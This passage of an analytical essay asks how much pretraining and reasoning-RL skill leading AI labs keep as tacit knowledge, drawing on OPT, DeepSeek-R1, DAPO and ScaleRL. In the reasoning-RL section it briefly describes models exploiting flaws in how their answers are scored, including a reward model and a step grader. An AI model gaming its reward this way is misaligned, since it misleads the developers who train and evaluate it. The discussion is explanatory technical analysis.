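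A new manufacturing technology then appears, and experience with the old one doesn't help workers use it. Suppose an experienced British worker makes 100 units a day with the old technology, and a beginner in either country would make 80 with the new one. British firms have no reason to switch. An American firm pays two-thirds of the British wage, so its labor cost per unit with the new technology is about 17% lower, and it can enter the market. At that wage, entry is profitable as long as a beginner can make more than about 67 units a day.

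American productivity now rises quickly because the country is at the steep start of its learning curve, while British productivity hardly moves. America takes the lead once its workers produce more than British workers. British firms could have prevented this by accepting lower output for a while, but no single firm gained by going first because any lessons would have spread at once to every other firm in Britain.

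Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for leapfrogging. The wage gap must be large, and experience with the old technology must be of little use in the new one. The new technology must also look worse at first to experienced producers but eventually become much better.

Reasoning RL met the last condition but not the two before it. It built on and improved the pretrained models that leading companies already had. Followers could enter cheaply at Amodei's crossover point, but so could the leaders. AI companies can also keep some of what they learn to themselves for a while, so they have a reason to accept a slow start, unlike the British firms in the economic model. The model is therefore a better guide to a shift away from deep learning altogether than to the shifts so far.

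### Shifts that enhance skill and shifts that destroy it

Management researchers distinguish innovations that refine and improve existing skills from those that destroy them (Bergek et al., 2013, *Technological discontinuities and the challenge for incumbent firms*). Tushman and Anderson named these "competence-enhancing" and "competence-destroying" in 1986. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two upheavals in the search for cancer drugs, argues that an established firm's results depend on its access to the new skill as well as on the loss of its old skill.

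Reasoning RL and agentic training look competence-enhancing for companies that were already good at pretraining, because pretraining remains part of the process. Skill at pretraining would therefore keep its value even if it did not help a company learn reinforcement learning. In this respect, AI favors established companies even more than the EPROM business favored Intel, because a newcomer to EPROMs could make a 256K chip without first making a 64K chip.

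Some of what a chip maker learns while developing a process depends on the plant where it does the work, and *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that this knowledge is effectively lost when the process moves to another plant. In AI, by contrast, training code and model weights can be copied without loss. A newcomer can therefore start from a downloaded open-weight model, although it then depends on others for the next model.

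Published recipes help followers in AI much as shared customers and suppliers do in chip making. They let a follower skip some of the pioneer's failures, as chip makers seem to have done, judging by the low starting prices in Goldberg and colleagues' data. They also make the new skill easier for everyone to get, so even a shift that destroyed old skill might not give the pioneer a long lead. This help can stop too, if the companies that publish start keeping their methods secret.

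Chipmaking is a poor guide to how large any of these effects would be in AI. A 20% learning rate describes how costs fall as a factory repeats the same steps millions of times. An AI company makes few full-scale training runs with a new method and learns a lot from smaller experiments. A rival also needs to know how many months it will take to produce a comparable model, and it can't work that out from an estimate of cost per chip.

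The steps between chip generations were also modest. Each new DRAM chip typically stored four times as much as the last but did the same job, so the step was more like a larger pretraining run than the move to reasoning RL. If bigger leaps lose more skill, as Jovanovic and Nyarko assume, the chip estimates may overstate how much skill carries over when an AI company learns a new stage.

AI methods also change faster. A DRAM generation lasted three to five years, which gave followers time to learn. Siebert found that firms benefited from rivals' experience with the previous chip but not measurably from rivals' experience with the current one, and suggested that such knowledge takes time to absorb. AI companies probably need less time than chipmakers did, because much of what they have to learn comes as papers and code. If they needed as long, changes of focus every 12 to 18 months would leave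 followers permanently behind.

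## How much of the skill of pretraining has been written down?

Researchers have been writing up pretraining for longer than any later stage of training, so published recipes should have lowered the tacit barrier most for pretraining.

During pretraining, software slightly adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of text to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. If it is too low, the run wastes time on expensive chips, and if it is too high, the loss can jump and never come back down. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the learning rate and data mixture for a model with 175 billion parameters, but offered little help in choosing those settings for a different model or rescuing a run that went wrong.

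### What Meta's engineers recorded

Meta set out to build a model of the same size as GPT-3 and with roughly the same ability. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team trained this model, OPT-175B, on 992 chips over about two months. Meta AI announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it was also releasing the team's notes, including the full logbook.

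OPT's engineers borrowed most of their settings from GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of instability, but they still had to change the learning rate by hand during the run. When the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They noticed that when the run was failing, the outputs of the model's last layer grew sharply and a scaling factor in the software crashed to zero. The software multiplied the loss by this factor to keep small corrections from vanishing, because OPT stored its weights in a 16-bit format that rounds very small numbers to zero. To choose a copy, the engineers looked for a point where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the outputs would shrink.

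Other remedies were guesses. The engineers tried a simpler method of adjusting the parameters, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor rescued the run only some of the time. They had also dropped several parts of a public dataset called the Pile. Some of these seemed to make a much smaller model unstable, and the team described the rest only as "otherwise deemed unsuitable".

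While Meta was training OPT-175B, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. Glenn Lockwood estimates in his notes on the run, *OPT-175B*, that the chips did useful work only 52% to 59% of the time. He assumes they always ran at the highest speed Meta reported, so the true share was probably a little higher.

Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a larger model from 2022. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), its loss jumped on about twenty occasions, and the engineers recovered only by returning to an earlier copy of the model and skipping some batches of data. Two expert teams settled on different remedies for the same problem, which suggests that neither understood it well.

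In Collins's terms, most of this was relational tacit knowledge, since Meta's engineers could write it down once they decided to. But the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European models, notes that developers have released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions", and its example is still OPT's. A logbook can show that engineers lowered the learning rate on a certain day, but a reader training a different model still has to judge when to do the same.

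### How long it took to copy GPT-3

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3. Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied how such models spread, counted it as the first successful explicit replication of GPT-3.

Those 23 months are a poor measure of the tacit barrier. Cottier found that DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3, Gopher, within about seven months, though it didn't publish until December 2021. He estimated that Meta's own project took 78 days. That excludes some of the practice Meta's researchers got from training smaller models earlier, but much of the delay probably passed before anyone at Meta tried to copy GPT-3. Cottier thought it mattered a great deal how much attention a lab paid to large models. DeepMind had already been working towards models of this size, while Google was less interested and took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

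Among the obstacles, Cottier ranked access to computing power first and expertise in machine learning and engineering second. He also modelled how far money could make up for missing skill. In slightly simplified form, the computing bill for a replication is

cost = B × K × D / U

where B is the price of renting chips for the final run if they worked at full theoretical speed, about $0.8 million. K is how many times the final run's computing the whole project uses, including tests and failures. D is the price the team pays relative to the standard rental price, and U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that it achieves.

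- A leading laboratory might manage K = 2, D = 0.3 and U = 0.5, for a bill of about $1 million.
- Four people with two years' combined experience might manage K = 5, D = 0.63 and U = 0.3, for a bill of about $8.6 million.

Part of this difference comes from owning chips instead of renting them. If D is the same for both teams, the less skilled team pays about four times as much. For a company like Meta, then, lacking the skill would have added a few million dollars in computing costs, which it could easily afford. However, these inputs are rough judgments, and the formula measures cost but not time.

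Followers also had better software than OpenAI had started with. Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, two free tools for splitting a model across many chips, handled much of the work that had required specialist engineers. Cottier found that several teams building models of GPT-3's size relied on them.

### Judgments that became rules

Before 2020, deciding how large to make a model was largely guesswork. That January, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published scaling laws showing that loss falls predictably as models, datasets and computing budgets grow. Developers could now run small experiments and extrapolate. In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a revised law:

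L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is now the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 2.00. A model with 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so the smaller model needs about a third as much computation.

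The 2020 version, the first written rule, advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. Developers who followed it built models that were too big for their data. Meta finished training OPT-175B, a model the size of GPT-3, two months before the correction appeared.

Also in March 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues published a method called µP for carrying settings from small models to large ones. Normally the best learning rate changes as a model gets wider, so engineers had to guess it at each new size. µP ties each layer's starting values and learning rate to the layer's width, which keeps the best setting roughly constant. With the most common training software, a typical inner layer that is 16 times as wide gets a sixteenth of the learning rate. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the results to train one with 6.7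 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the large run.

Training runs also became more stable. An international team trained *BLOOM* (2022), a model about the same size as OPT-175B, with less human intervention than Meta had needed. The loss jumped only once, and the model recovered quickly. Part of the reason was probably bfloat16, a number format that covers a far wider range than the one OPT used and largely removes the need for the scaling factor that Meta's engineers had to watch.

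By December 2024, a company could publish a nearly complete set of settings for a pretraining run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the learning rate at every stage of a run covering 14.8 trillion tokens. The rate climbs to 0.00022 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there until the model has trained on 10 trillion tokens, falls to a tenth of its peak over the next 4.3 trillion, and drops once more near the end. DeepSeek's engineers never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model during the run.

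DeepSeek's engineers also replaced one judgment with a rule. V3's mixture-of-experts design sends each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks, called experts, in most layers. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers used to add a penalty for imbalance and had to judge its strength, because a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's software instead made overloaded experts slightly less likely to receive tokens and underloaded experts slightly more likely. In the company's tests, this raised most benchmark scores. But the engineers kept a very small penalty as a safeguard and stopped these adjustments for the last 500 billion tokens of training. Another team would not learn to do either from the rule alone.

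Fully open projects have released what DeepSeek kept back. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo in February 2024 with its training data, code and logs, so a newcomer can start from a tested data mixture instead of designing one. Marin, a project led from Stanford that began in 2025, runs its experiments in public and records its failures. When the loss kept jumping in its 32-billion-parameter model, the team recorded several remedies that failed and one that worked, an extra step that stops certain values inside the model from growing too large. OLMo's developers had already published this step as part of their second model, but Marin's team learned it from its own run, which suggests that publication alone doesn't always transfer a skill.

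Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published its *Smol Training Playbook* in October 2025. The playbook sets out a procedure for planning a run, in which a team starts from a proven recipe, changes one thing at a time and keeps only the changes that tests support. Hugging Face had to restart its own run for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, after a trillion tokens because of a bug in how the software assigned random numbers to different chips. The team suspected a problem because the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same point in training. A newcomer with no earlier model for comparison might have let the run continue.

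### What is still missing

DeepSeek reported that it had raised the share of mathematics and programming in V3's training data, but gave no proportions. These may be the most valuable detail it left out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Since the datasets were public, the experiment also shows that a lot of skill with data has already been codified, but it can't show how much better the private datasets are.

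Patel and Han's largest runs used about 300,000 times less computing power than DeepSeek-V3, and results at that scale can mislead. Some improvements do little or nothing for a small model but help a large one a great deal. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Its example is a mixture-of-experts design that improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. If real improvements behave like this, a follower that can run only small experiments may discard a method that would have worked at full scale. The companies that do large runs would learn which methods work at that scale, and everyone else would have to wait for them to publish their findings.

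DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the company's earlier research and experiments. The published settings came from that work. A rival can copy them, but if it changes the data or the design, it may have to repeat many of the experiments.

A competent team with enough chips can now repeat the kinds of pretraining runs that others have described, with far less trial and error than Meta needed in 2021. Published work helps much less when a company wants to attempt a run larger than any that has been described.

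### Did pretraining develop new secrets in 2026?

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining progress in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposed that companies track their pretrained base models by log-perplexity, another name for the loss. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

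In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A follower could read this as bad news, because the leader had suddenly started improving much faster at a supposedly well-documented skill. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the record as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining still had room to improve.

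Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later training stages. Some of the catching up that people credit to published recipes may therefore have happened because pretraining, at least at OpenAI, hardly improved while rivals were learning to do it.

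OpenAI may have developed important new methods that it has not published. If so, the tacit barrier in pretraining could have risen without a new paradigm, though the company might have carefully documented many of these methods, which would make them secret rather than tacit. Several other explanations involve less new skill, or none.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used computing power that it could not exploit before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for at least one more very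 large run, which outsiders usually expect to take three to four months. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks any more dramatic explanation should have to be more convincing.

If gw is right, invention surged less than the graph suggests. But gw's account also implies that OpenAI, with some of the world's most experienced pretraining staff, could not get larger runs to work for two years while DeepSeek and others were publishing detailed recipes. That would be strong evidence that training at a new scale still takes skill nobody has written down. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI gave more of its staff and chips to reasoning RL.

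More computing power could account for much of the fall in loss. Under Hoffmann's law, if a developer chooses the best balance of model size and data, the gap between the loss and its lowest possible value, or floor, shrinks roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.15. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.5, getting from 0.91 to 0.76 with no improvement in method would take about 19 times as much computing power. If the floor is 0.3, it would take about 6 times as much. These figures give only a sense of scale, because nobody outside OpenAI knows the real floor and Hoffmann measured other kinds of text. But increases of that size are plausible for a company that had held back on pretraining for two years.

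The measurement could also exaggerate the change. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the record may not correct for this. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token makes each one harder to predict. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96, enough to cancel two years of progress at the old rate. The slow years would then look slower than they were, and the factor of seven would be too high. But a switch in 2024 could not explain a fall that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. The sample is also all code, so a company that added more code to its training data would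 score better but might not improve as much on other text.

The record also doesn't show whether OpenAI was pulling ahead of its rivals or catching up with them. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows Anthropic's loss falling over time as well. But models with different tokenizers and training data get different scores, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. If Anthropic or Google had already solved the problems that held OpenAI back, the steep part of OpenAI's curve would partly show it catching up after losing its lead.

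The delay from pretraining may grow again, although the simple model of decaying delays assumed that the delay from each training stage only shrinks once the stage has appeared. Every large increase in scale can bring instabilities and bugs that smaller runs never showed, and only the companies that attempt the increase can practise fixing them. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. If OpenAI keeps those advances to itself, followers could fall behind in the stage of training they know best.

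## What new skill did reinforcement learning for reasoning require?

During pretraining, a model learns from text that engineers collected before the run. In reasoning RL, the model writes its own training material during the run, and a program selects which of it to reinforce. Small faults can therefore grow. If the model starts to ramble and the software doesn't discourage it, the next round of training starts from a model that rambles more.

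OpenAI showed with o1-preview in September 2024 that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked, but released no details of the training. Rivals had to work out the recipe themselves and then learn to keep a training run from going wrong.

### The training loop

One round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its reasoning. Sixteen is a common number.
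2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The software compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The best-known version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It gives each answer a score called its advantage:

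advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a pointless step in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Training relies on these errors averaging out over many answers.

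If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, although the company has paid to generate it. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time will produce eight correct answers about 66% of the time. If it succeeds only 1% of the time, all eight will be wrong about 92% of the time. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted. Engineers therefore need questions of the right difficulty, which changes as the model improves.

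GRPO simplified proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that companies already used to tune models to people's preferences. PPO needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The second model takes a lot of memory, and its prediction is especially hard to make when the first model may revise its reasoning later. GRPO replaces this prediction with the group's average score. As Lambert explains, it usually needs many more answers per question than older methods, because each answer is scored only against the others.

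DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1-preview came out, so the core of the method was already written down when the paradigm began. Rivals lacked experience running it for thousands of steps on a large model.

### How the loop goes wrong

GRPO needs the answers in a group to differ, but training tends to make them alike. In *DAPO*, a project led from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the answers to some questions soon became nearly identical. They traced the problem partly to clipping, a safeguard that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Likely tokens therefore become near-certain, while unlikely ones that might lead to a better solution hardly gain. Yu and colleagues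 raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%, and the answers stayed more varied.

Variety turned out to be an unreliable guide to how well a run is going. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Meta, compared two runs in which variety fell almost identically. The run with larger batches did much better on new problems throughout.

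Answer length causes a subtler problem. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before it averages over answers. Each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token answer, which does too little to discourage long, wrong answers. Yu and colleagues saw answers fill up with repetition and gibberish, and fixed this by giving every token in the group the same weight. But DeepSeek's model also wrote longer answers as it learned to check its work and try alternatives, so engineers have to judge whether growth in length is useful or a fault.

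They also have to set a maximum length for answers. Marking every answer that hits the limit as wrong penalizes some sound reasoning just for being long. Khatri and colleagues found that when 10–15% of answers ran over the limit, training usually deteriorated and did not recover without intervention. In most of their runs, the software interrupted long answers with a sentence saying that time was up and the model should now answer.

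A model can also earn high rewards by exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored. In an example from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a second model scored answers for helpfulness, and the scores kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell. For reasoning, DeepSeek mostly used fixed rules that compared the final answer with a known one or ran code against tests. These rules didn't cover mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

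Writing good checks takes some craft. DeepSeek collected more than 7,600 contest programming problems whose original tests were not public. It had an older model write new tests, discarded those that rejected correct programs, and selected from the rest those that caught wrong ones. Yu and colleagues had a model rewrite mathematics questions so that every answer was a whole number, which a simple program can check reliably. If the original answer was 11 − 2√6, for example, the new question gave its form as k − m√n and asked for k + m + n, which is 19.

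The least obvious failure came from the software. Companies usually generate answers with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. The two round numbers differently, so the same model gives slightly different probabilities in each. GRPO compares these probabilities to set how far to adjust a token's probability, so tiny differences can distort the training. The Chinese company MiniMax found that the mismatch was worst in the model's last layer and used more precise arithmetic there. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to their basic recipe, the estimated ceiling on the model's success rate rose from 52% to 61%. An engineer with years of pretraining experience would have had little reason to look for this problem, since pretraining does not involve generating answers.

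Some experience with older reinforcement learning was misleading. When companies tune a model to people's preferences, they usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. In reasoning RL, the model has to move a long way over thousands of steps. Yu and colleagues dropped the penalty, and DeepSeek kept it but regularly updated the starting point. DeepSeek also found that PPO did much worse than GRPO on a mathematics test when one PPO setting was left at the default in most open-source software, but nearly as well once they changed it. A team that kept the default might have wrongly concluded that PPO itself was the problem.

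### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described several approaches that had failed, but said they might still work for others. One was the process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. The researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was right. The model being trained also learned to exploit the grader, and retraining the grader complicated the process and took more resources.

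They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which had helped DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go. They broke an answer into parts and explored many possible continuations of each. But text offers far more continuations than a board game. When they limited the number, the search could get stuck on answers that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. They also could not train a model to judge unfinished answers well enough to guide the search.

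The choice of base model mattered too. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion made no meaningful progress on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. Reinforcement learning worked well only when the team moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

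However, size can't be the whole explanation. In a later experiment, DeepSeek applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that its developer, Alibaba, had specialised in mathematics. It scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Lambert's *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (Interconnects, 2025), written the day after R1's release, pointed out that researchers could not say in general what made a base model suitable. A team would therefore have to try the method on a model to find out whether it was suitable.

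The list of failures was probably useful to rivals. Until then, according to Interconnects, outsiders had relied on "potentially misleading blog posts" about how reasoning models worked. Researchers were already moving away from the theory that o1 used explicit search, and DeepSeek's report gave them another reason to stop pursuing it.

### What happened when others followed the recipe

DeepSeek published R1's model weights and a general account of the method, but not its code or training data. DAPO is the best test of how far that account could take a capable team. Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model on which DeepSeek had also tried its method, and got 30% on AIME 2024 with plain GRPO. DeepSeek had reported 47% on the same test.

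They then added one fix after another:

| Change, added to those above it | What it does | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | Starting point | 30% |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers that hit the length limit | 36% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Soft length penalty | Lowers the reward gradually as an answer nears the limit | 41% |
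| Token-level averaging | Gives each token equal weight, however long its answer | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | Replaces groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Dynamic sampling made the largest difference, and without it the recipe was still five points short of DeepSeek's score. But Yu and colleagues added each fix on top of the previous ones, so the table can't show what any of them would have done alone. Token-level averaging added only one point, though they kept it because it made training more stable.

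Yu and colleagues suspected that a strong team working from published instructions had fallen 17 points short because DeepSeek had left important details out of its paper, which is a simpler explanation than a tacit barrier. A later, expanded version of the R1 paper supports them. DeepSeek had set R1's clipping limit to 10 instead of the usual 0.2, which let a token's probability rise elevenfold in one round, and the paper calls this setting crucial. Yu and colleagues had found a milder version of the same remedy themselves.

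The expanded paper also shows that DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens in its experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, while DAPO's limit was 20,480. Fewer answers would have reached the higher limit, so DeepSeek may have had less need for the fixes that dealt with long answers. The two teams also used different questions, since DeepSeek trained on programming and science as well as mathematics. So part of the 17 points came from unpublished settings, which are not tacit knowledge because DeepSeek could have written them in a few lines. Another part may have come from differences in data, which are not tacit knowledge either.

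Yu and colleagues still had to acquire skill to close the gap. They wrote that even a carefully reasoned change often had unexpected effects, because each part of the system influenced the others. Rising rewards did not guarantee progress, since they often had little to do with accuracy on new questions. The team watched the length and variety of the answers to tell whether a run was going wrong, much as Meta's engineers had watched the last layer's outputs while training OPT-175B.

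They published their results, code and data on March 17, 2025, eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1. If they started when R1 appeared, a well-resourced team needed only those eight weeks to slightly exceed DeepSeek's result on this model. But their system ran on existing software, an open-source framework called verl that was first described in 2024 for an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

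### Predicting a long run from a short one

DAPO showed which fixes worked on one model with one amount of training, but not whether they would still work in a much longer run. Researchers had used scaling laws to answer that kind of question in pretraining since 2020. Khatri and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that scaling up reinforcement learning was still "more art than science", and tried to make it more predictable.

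They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour.) They first compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then took out one component at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Finally, they ran the full recipe for 100,000. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 questions that they had kept out of training, and fitted a curve to the results:

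R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R is the share of answers that are correct after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the number of GPU-hours needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve climbs slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off.

For the longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 GPU-hours. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, with M at about 10,900 and B at 1.70. The second half of the run followed the prediction closely. The kind of curve used for pretraining would have done badly here, because a fit to the same results predicted that the model would eventually get every question right.

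The prediction was easier than it sounds. With those values, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and doubling the training raised this only to 98%. The curve mainly predicted correctly that the model would level off and that the run would stay stable. Predicting stability was still useful, because the team's version of DeepSeek's published recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

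The curve is probably more useful for choosing between training recipes. Khatri and colleagues found that some recipes improved quickly but levelled off early, while others started slowly and ended up ahead. Larger batches, for example, looked worse in short runs but reached a higher ceiling. A developer who compared only short runs would pick the wrong recipe in such cases, but fitting the curve can reveal the mistake before the full run. Only a few choices changed the ceiling much, including the formula for updating the model and the precision of the arithmetic. Many others, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly affected how fast the model reached the ceiling, if they mattered at all.

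The team still ran into unpredictable problems with GSPO, a method published by Alibaba's Qwen researchers. The published clipping range worked poorly on their model, and they had to use values about ten times as large. Even then, several runs suddenly got worse partway through. Restarting from an earlier saved copy fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger one. The team looked for a bug, found none, and chose another method.

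The curve also assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, so a company that changes either has to fit a new curve. It predicts success on questions like those in training. Khatri and colleagues saw signs that gains on those questions carried over to other tests, but did not find a rule for how much.

### How long codification took

Measured from o1-preview, the main steps came quickly:

| Date | What became public | Time from o1-preview |
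|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The GRPO algorithm | 7 months before |
| January 2025 | R1's weights, general method and failed attempts | 4 months after |
| March 2025 | DAPO's code, data and settings | 6 months after |
| September 2025 | A peer-reviewed R1 paper with more training details | 12 months after |
| October 2025 | ScaleRL's recipe and fitted curve | 13 months after |

An open recipe that others could run arrived about six months after the first demonstration. The equivalent gap in pretraining, from GPT-3 to OPT-175B, was 23 months, though Meta probably did not spend all of that time trying to reproduce GPT-3.

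The six-month figure makes the open recipe look somewhat better than it was. DAPO reached 50% with a 32-billion-parameter model, while the full R1 scored 79.8%, so DAPO had not shown that an outsider could train a model as good as R1. The more complete account of R1 took a year, and came partly because DeepSeek submitted the work to the journal *Nature*. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

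Codifying the skill also took a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours for the training that turned V3 into R1. Khatri and colleagues used more than 2.7 times as many, on newer and faster chips, to learn which parts of such a recipe matter. Few universities could have paid for that, so followers without large budgets depend on companies like Meta choosing to publish.

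### How much of the skill was new?

The case for a reset rests on the failures. Pretraining experience does not teach an engineer to write a check that a model can't cheat, to notice that two programs compute different values for the same probability, or to predict which training questions will be useful next week. A capable team working from DeepSeek's published account fell well short of DeepSeek's result, and some of the missing pieces took a year to appear.

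However, R1 was built on V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the reasoning stage cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Excluding earlier experiments, DeepSeek had therefore spent most of the money before reasoning RL began, which is consistent with Amodei's crossover point. DeepSeek also reused some of its engineering. The system that spread V3's training across many chips also ran the updates to R1, and V3's ability to predict more than one token at a time made generating answers faster.

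Besides engineering, V3 may have contributed some reasoning habits picked up indirectly from OpenAI's models. Its pretraining data included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages contained answers written by those models. For its later experiment, DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba had released it before o1-preview, so its training data could not have included a reasoning model's output. That model still improved, so the method does not depend on borrowed habits, although R1 may have benefited from them.

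DeepSeek also had experience with reinforcement learning, having used GRPO on mathematics since at least February 2024, almost a year before R1. Its speed after o1-preview is evidence of how quickly a practised team can follow, but we can infer little from it about a team that starts on the day of the leader's announcement.

A follower could also skip much of the learning. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached 47% for DeepSeek and 50% for DAPO. A company that only wanted a good small reasoning model could therefore do better by distillation than by learning to do reinforcement learning itself, at least once another developer had released a strong model.

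Reinforcement learning for reasoning did require new skill, but most of it was easy to write down once someone had found it. Nearly all the fixes fit into a few lines of code or a short list of settings, which makes them what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, or simply secrets. The reset probably delayed companies with a strong base model and an experienced team by a matter of months. Interconnects similarly concluded from R1 that new technical recipes "normally aren't moats". Companies without a strong base model faced a longer delay, as the accumulation view predicts.

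This estimate covers only the skill followers needed to build their own reasoning models. OpenAI has not published o1's recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much of its method they have rediscovered. The next model, o3, used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as o1. Several of the failures Khatri and colleagues encountered appeared only after thousands of GPU-hours, and a longer run on a larger model may produce others that no published recipe covers.

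## What new skill does agentic training require?

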